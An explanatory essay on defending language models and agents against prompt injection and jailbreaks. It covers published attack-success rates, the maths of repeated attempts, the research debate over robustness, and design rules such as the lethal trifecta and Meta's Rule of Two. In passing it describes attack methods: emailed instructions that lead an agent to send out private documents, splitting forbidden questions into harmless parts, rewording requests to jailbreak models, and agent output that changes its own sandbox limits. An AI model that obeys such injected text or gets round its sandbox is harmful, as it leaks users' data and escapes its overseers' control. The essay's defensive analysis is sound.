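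Related designs make the same trade-off. Microsoft's FIDES also tracks where information comes from (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*). A paper by 11 researchers offers several patterns that deliberately prevent an agent from doing arbitrary tasks (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*).

### Figures in the 2026 system cards

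Developers now publish prompt-injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. They choose the tests themselves, but Anthropic developed one benchmark with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, according to TechFeed. That benchmark replaced an older one on which Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score.

The new benchmark contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports a 2.0% chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds against Claude Opus 5, compared with 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5, 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The GPT-5.6 Sol figure comes from tests by a competitor of OpenAI.

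Results depend heavily on what the agent is doing and which safeguards are running. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker targeting Opus 4.8 in a programming environment succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09% with them. When Opus 5 used a browser, attacks succeeded 3.70% of the time without safeguards. With safeguards, none succeeded in 129 scenarios, as The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reports. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real use, zero successful attacks in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

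OpenAI's August figures for GPT-5.6 come from attacks written by GPT-Red, at least for injections typed into the chat. About 0.05% of those injections succeeded against Sol. Injections that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded 2.94% to 3.77% of the time across the three versions of the model, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). OpenAI's rates can't be compared with Anthropic's because the attackers and tasks were different.

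The trend is still downward. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5, released in September, matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every published injection test. In October, *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported progress in the small Claude Haiku 5.5 as well.

### Repeated attempts

As in the estimate for the late 2025 contest, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance per attempt. With p = 1% and n = 250, roughly the number of attempts in the tests of PIPETTE, it is about 92%. Anthropic reported a rate of around 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 in its browser extension, where improved safeguards cut the share of individual attacks that worked from 8.0% to 1.4%. The attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, so the share of environments that the attacker eventually broke could be much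 higher.

How much higher depends on whether the attempts are independent. Some published results cover both single and repeated attempts, so readers can check this. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the figures for Opus 4.5, which come from an older Gray Swan benchmark.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
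|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula's predictions are too high every time, and the error is largest for 100 attempts. (For Opus 5 the gap is small enough that rounding could account for most of it.) The likely reason is that some targets are much easier than others. If 50 scenarios each have a success rate of exactly 1%, 250 attempts on each should break about 46 of them. If one scenario has a rate of 50% and the other 49 can't be broken, the average is still 1%, but the attacker can break only one scenario, however many attempts he makes. Whenever success rates differ between targets, the combined figure is lower than the formula gives for the average rate.

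An attacker who learns from failures can make later attempts better than earlier ones. He and colleagues tested SecOPD, another kind of training against injections, on the open model Qwen3.6-27B, and fixed attacks succeeded only 0.5% of the time. An attacker that revised its injections up to 248 times succeeded in 12 of 40 cases. Those cases weren't a random sample, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but the 0.5% rate doesn't measure the risk from a persistent attacker. A defender can also learn from failed attempts, for instance by closing an account that keeps sending injections.

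Attacks on different users are not independent. If 250 users ask the same assistant to read the same poisoned page, they all face the same attack on the same model. The injection may fail for nearly everyone, but if it works for one user, it will probably work for many.

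## Arguments over where defence effort should go

Current defences make attacks on language models rarer but do not rule them out, and researchers disagree about how to respond. Some want to work on smaller problems that they can measure properly, while others want to restrict what the model can do, on the assumption that attackers will fool it.

The most pessimistic assessment is *Position*, by Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Carlini and Tramèr, who broke many of the image defences. The group points out that ten years of work on small changes to images has left even that simple problem largely unsolved. They argue that the problems with language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate, and that another decade of research may produce no meaningful progress.

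### Why jailbreaks are harder than altered pictures

A program can check whether an attack on an image classifier succeeded, because success means that a small change to the image produced a wrong label. A jailbreak succeeds if the reply is harmful, and harm has no formal definition. Early tests searched the reply for set phrases. Later tests mostly use another language model to judge the reply, so a reply counts as harmful if that model classifies it as harmful.

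Researchers also have no natural limit to place on attacks against chatbots. A chatbot should withhold a forbidden reply whatever the user types, so any input could be an attack. With image classifiers, limiting how much an attacker can change a picture makes sense because the right label depends on the picture. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog, the classifier is right to answer "dog". Some attacks on chatbots are trivial, such as pasting in harmful text and asking the model to repeat it, because the user learns nothing new.

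Harm has no mathematical formula, so an automated attack has no obvious loss to maximise. Attackers have to optimise for a proxy, such as making the model begin its reply with compliant words, and the search over tokens is often little better than random. Defenders also lack a formula to work with, and a certified defence needs a precisely stated property to prove. They instead train models on known attacks or add filters, but neither method gives a guarantee that researchers can analyse.

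Rando and colleagues also write that the best attacks often come from human experts and that optimisation can't find them. The 2024 evidence they cite supported this, but GPT-Red has since done better than most people on fixed scenarios.

Evaluation is difficult partly because automated judges are unreliable. Many count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. A judge can also miss the same harmful replies as the defence under test. If a filter and a judge both miss the same 10 of 100 harmful replies, the filter blocks the other 90, the judge labels the 10 that get through as harmless, and the measured attack success rate is zero. Using a human judge doesn't always help, because someone without expertise can't easily tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Companies also update their models without notice, so other researchers often can't repeat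 a test.

The argument about definitions applies much less to agents. Rando and colleagues count defining success as one of the difficulties of prompt injection, but they acknowledge that the attacker's goal is often clear. AgentDojo, for example, uses ordinary software to check whether an agent sent an email it shouldn't have.

The argument is most convincing for unlearning, which means removing something from a trained model. Researchers first defined this as making the model indistinguishable from one trained without a particular record, and exact methods exist for this. Developers now want to remove whole subjects, such as the contents of the Harry Potter books. A model could have learned the plots from reviews and Wikipedia as well as from the books, so there is no definite list of records to remove.

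### Is the pessimism justified?

Rando and colleagues consider several objections to their own position, including that research has become harder because it finally deals with real security problems. Researchers could have defined an easier version of jailbreaking, for instance one in which the attacker can add only a fixed-length prefix, but they have mostly chosen to study attackers without such limits. This choice addresses the complaint by Gilmer's group that nobody could name a real attacker who followed the rules of image research. But it doesn't make the results easier to measure, so the objection and the original position can both be right.

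Another objection is that preventing jailbreaks is simpler than classifying pictures. An image classifier has to recognise guacamole without mistaking a cat for it, while a chatbot only has to keep certain information from everyone. Rando and colleagues reply that a user can split a forbidden question into innocent ones. If the film chatbot must never give away an ending, a user could ask which actors appear in the last scene, who attends the funeral, and who returns for the sequel. Each answer seems harmless, but together they reveal who died.

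Schwinn and colleagues point out that text gives defenders one advantage. A filter can check a chatbot's reply and block it, whereas a classifier's label, such as "cat", contains nothing to inspect. Anthropic's results with constitutional classifiers suggest that filtering works fairly well for a few narrow subjects, such as chemical weapons. Filtering is much less promising for harm in general, where people disagree about what to block.

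Many researchers also believe that progress is already happening, because newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attacks but say that resistance to the worst ones has barely improved. That claim now looks too strong, at least for agents. In the late 2025 contest, hundreds of people searched for the worst attacks, and they broke every main scenario against the weakest model but only about a third against the strongest. A gap that large is hard to explain by average behaviour alone, though the strongest model is still far from secure.

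### Smaller problems that researchers can measure

Rando and colleagues propose that every paper should say whether it studies a real security risk or tries to advance scientific understanding, and that reviewers should judge it accordingly. A paper about a real risk can be valuable without a precise definition of harm, as long as the potential harm is clear and immediate. A scientific paper should study a formal sub-problem, much as earlier researchers studied bounded perturbations.

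Schwinn and colleagues independently reached similar conclusions and describe what such sub-problems might look like. A researcher could test whether an attack makes a model use slurs, which a program can detect by searching for words, instead of testing for harm in general. Researchers could also report each kind of harm separately. Some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, although certain models do this freely because their developers never trained them not to. A combined score then mixes resistance to attack with a decision about what the model should do.

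They also propose that a developer train a model to keep a key secret unless the user enters one particular hidden input. The tester knows that a successful input exists, so a failed attack must have been inadequate. This would restore a way of spotting faulty tests that the field lost when it moved to language models.

The two proposals differ mainly in emphasis. Rando's group allows for untidy demonstrations on commercial products, while Schwinn's group wants universities to concentrate on open models, public leaderboards and attacks with published code. Both groups accept that some researchers should keep studying the full problem.

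Simplified problems may stop resembling real attacks, and Schwinn and colleagues give examples that count against their own position. Image defences that did well against small pixel changes sometimes failed when someone altered the colours. People also discovered that changing the tense or politeness of a request could jailbreak most leading language models, a weakness that automated attacks had missed. A hidden-key test would measure how well an attack searches, but it would not have revealed either weakness.

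Rando and colleagues also write that researchers who can't solve carefully defined problems have "little hope" of solving the broader ones. That doesn't quite follow, because it assumes that security has to come from the model. A bank assistant with no ability to transfer money can't be tricked into transferring it, even if its designer doesn't understand adversarial examples.

### Has work on defences stalled?

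*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) argues that the field's own standards have held defences back. Kevin Eykholt, whose stickers had fooled a stop sign classifier, and his colleagues counted 21 attack papers and four defence papers on evasion at two leading security conferences in 2023, an even wider gap than in Zhang's larger count. They blame reviewers who accept generous assumptions about attackers but expect a defence to be nearly perfect and to sit inside the model. All 31 evasion defences in a widely used IBM code library either change the model or filter its inputs.

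Their example of a generous assumption is an attack on software that flags improper access to hospital records. The attacker is a nurse or doctor who is assumed to know the model's internals and much of the access log. One week's log has about 82,500 entries on average, and in the version with partial knowledge the attacker needs to know about 24,700 of them. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe only 140 in a week. Anyone who could know the rest would probably work in the hospital's IT department and could bypass the software.

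Eykholt and colleagues prefer to detect an attack before it succeeds. An attacker who can only query a classifier usually has to send many nearly identical images before one fools it, so the team tested a detector that stores the last 50 queries and raises an alarm when two are too similar. They attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network 100 times with PGD and 100 times with Square Attack, which uses only the network's outputs.

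| Protection | Successful PGD attacks | Successful Square Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | 100 | 100 |
| Detector | 7 | 13 |
| Detector, attacker adds 35 rounds of ordinary pictures between attack rounds | 25 | 23 |

They report that the attack succeeded almost every time when the gaps were longer still. They argue that the detector is still useful because the attacker has to pay for extra queries and guess how long the detector's memory is, and a wrong guess alerts the defender.

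The PGD results are hard to apply to real systems. An attacker who knows the network's internals can run a copy on their own computer, where no detector monitors the queries. An attacker without that knowledge can train a substitute by sending the system ordinary pictures and then attack the substitute, as Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge. They found no false alarms in three test collections, including one of 117,577 landmark photographs. But real users send the same photograph twice or take several in quick succession, so a deployed detector would probably raise some false alarms.

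They argue persuasively that a defence can be useful without being perfect. Their criticism of reviewers is less convincing, because the repeat tests of 2018 and 2020 had given reviewers good reason to be suspicious. Reviewers could keep demanding adaptive attacks and also ask what resources each attack would require.

### Assuming that the model will be fooled

Biggio, whose work on attacks dates back to research on spam filters, ended a lecture in October 2025 with a similar recommendation. He said that securing a model in isolation is "tough" and called for research on making whole systems resilient. He made an exception for cases where the model has few inputs and attackers have little freedom.

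His group's work on web firewalls seems to fit this exception. The firewall looks for SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. The attacker can't alter these commands at will, because they still have to run. Adding machine learning to standard rules raised detection from 60% to more than 95%, and training against evasion then raised robustness from 40% to more than 90%. These are the inventors' own figures, but they are much better than those for most image or text defences.

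Language models accept any text from anyone, so Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, advises users to look at what an agent can do. He warns against combining three abilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. If an agent has all three, an attacker can email the user an instruction for the agent to find a private document and send it to the attacker. Removing any one ability stops the theft, because the agent then can't access the document, never reads the instruction, or can't send the document out.

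Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned this into a rule for developers. Unless a person approves its actions, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a single session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

The last property is broader than Willison's, so the rule also covers an agent that deletes files without sending anything. Meta presents the rule as a stopgap until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections.

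Meta's example is an email assistant that summarises new messages, looks things up in the inbox and sends replies. It has all three properties, so the rule forbids it from working unsupervised. The developer could let it read messages only from known senders, hide the rest of the inbox from it, or have the user approve each reply, but each of these changes makes the assistant less useful.

mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security researcher's note, welcomed the rule as a hard boundary and complained that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI still said that prompt injection could be fixed. OpenAI has since published advice of its own along similar lines. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells companies that a valid password or key may let an agent into a system but doesn't establish which actions it may take there. They should check on whose behalf it is acting and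 keep its tasks within set bounds.

An agent with only two of the properties can still be unsafe, although a diagram of the rule in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) labels every such combination "Safe". The Twitter bot that users hijacked in 2022 had only two, since it read strangers' posts and published replies but had no access to private data. A recruiter's assistant that reads résumés but can't take actions can still recommend an applicant who hid an instruction in theirs. In its text, Meta is more careful than the diagram and promises only that the rule avoids the most serious consequences.

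Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software security organisation OWASP, gave the same warning at a conference in June 2026. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fogel said the trifecta and the rule of two help limit damage but are not "complete defenses", and that researchers had already shown attacks that need only two of the properties. He also described how other restrictions can fail. In some attacks, a list of approved commands helped the attacker because it already contained every command the attack needed. In others, the agent's output changed the limits of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

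Fogel wants companies to add monitoring that can stop an agent as quickly as it acts, and to use short-lived credentials. He works for an AI security company, which has a commercial interest in such products. But his examples show that restrictions outside the model can be badly designed too, so someone has to attack them as thoroughly as researchers have attacked models.

### What official bodies advise

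In NIST's March 2025 taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues also advise developers to design around the model's weaknesses. They suggest assuming that a model exposed to malicious people can and will produce malicious output. They recommend, for example, using several models with different permissions, or letting a model reach untrusted sources only through narrow, well-defined interfaces.

They support this advice partly with theory. One result they cite is that if a model has any probability of misbehaving, some prompt exists that will make it do so. Roughly, the proof treats the model as a blend of a well-behaved model and a badly behaved one. Let r₀ be the initial odds that the text comes from the bad one, and suppose each sentence of a prompt is k times as likely to come from the bad model as from the good one. After n sentences, the odds are

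rₙ = r₀ · kⁿ.

If r₀ is one in a million and k is 2, then 20 sentences make the odds about even. If further training makes the bad model a thousand times less likely, the attacker needs only ten more sentences.

The result does not show that an attacker could find such a prompt, or that a filter would let it through. It also holds only if prompts can be as long as necessary. Vassilev and colleagues say that testing is still worthwhile because it can make attacks take more effort than most attackers will put in. They leave it to each organisation to decide how much risk to accept.

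They also warn against judging a defence by security alone. A design is "Pareto inefficient" if another is better in one respect and no worse in any other, and nobody should choose it. Among the remaining designs, more security means less accuracy or usefulness, and mathematics can't determine which design a hospital or a bank should prefer.

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, one of its technical directors. He considers the familiar comparison between the two dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection can be fixed in a similar way.

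Suppose a library's website builds a database command by joining "find books by" to whatever a visitor types. A visitor could type an author's name followed by a command to delete the catalogue, and the database might carry it out. The standard defence is a parameterised query, in which the website sends the database a command with a blank for the author's name. The database determines what the command does before it fills in the blank, so it treats whatever the visitor typed only as a name to search for.

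A language model has no equivalent of the blank that a database query can reserve for user input, so David C thinks developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as fully as SQL injection. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that has been tricked into using its special privileges for someone who lacks them, and programmers can normally fix one. He suggests that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

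He advises limiting the model's actions with ordinary software that follows fixed rules. When an agent reads text from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. An agent reading a stranger's email could then use only the tools that the stranger could. Marking untrusted text can make attacks harder, but lists of forbidden phrases do little because an attacker can always reword the attack. He also tells buyers to distrust any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and recommends logging failed tool calls, which may reveal an attacker who is still experimenting.

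The SQL comparison remains useful for one kind of defence. CaMeL, which David C cites as an early example of protection by design, finalises its program before it reads any untrusted text, much as a database sets the structure of a parameterised query before inserting the values.

He also fears that companies are now adding language models to their products the way many websites added databases, with little protection against attack. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after those databases were already in place, and it took about a decade of break-ins before safer defaults made the attacks rare.

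### Secret safeguards

Companies often combine several filters and other safeguards and keep some details secret. Supporters of this approach argue that it may be enough, even if no single layer is reliable. Rando and colleagues agree that it has clearly helped to protect users, but object that outsiders can't properly test a system without knowing what it contains.

After Zou's group published its suffix attack in 2023, some companies soon updated their models to resist it. According to Schwinn and colleagues, it is still unclear whether those models became fundamentally more robust or only gained an obstacle that outsiders couldn't see. Researchers need to know which happened when they decide which defence to build on, though a customer may not care as long as the attack fails.

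Security engineers usually follow Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should remain secure even if the attacker knows how it works. The detector tested by Eykholt and colleagues doesn't meet this standard, because an attacker who knows the length of its memory can evade it by waiting long enough. Keeping the length secret still helps somewhat, because a wrong guess exposes the attacker. But if an employee leaked it or an attacker worked it out, every customer could lose that protection at once.

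This suggests keeping some details, such as a filter's exact settings, from the public while letting independent researchers attack the system with full knowledge of it. Schwinn and colleagues also want companies to offer researchers fixed model versions for a guaranteed period, so that other groups can check the researchers' findings.

Private testing still leaves the public dependent on what the company chooses to report, as happened with the outside tests of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers.
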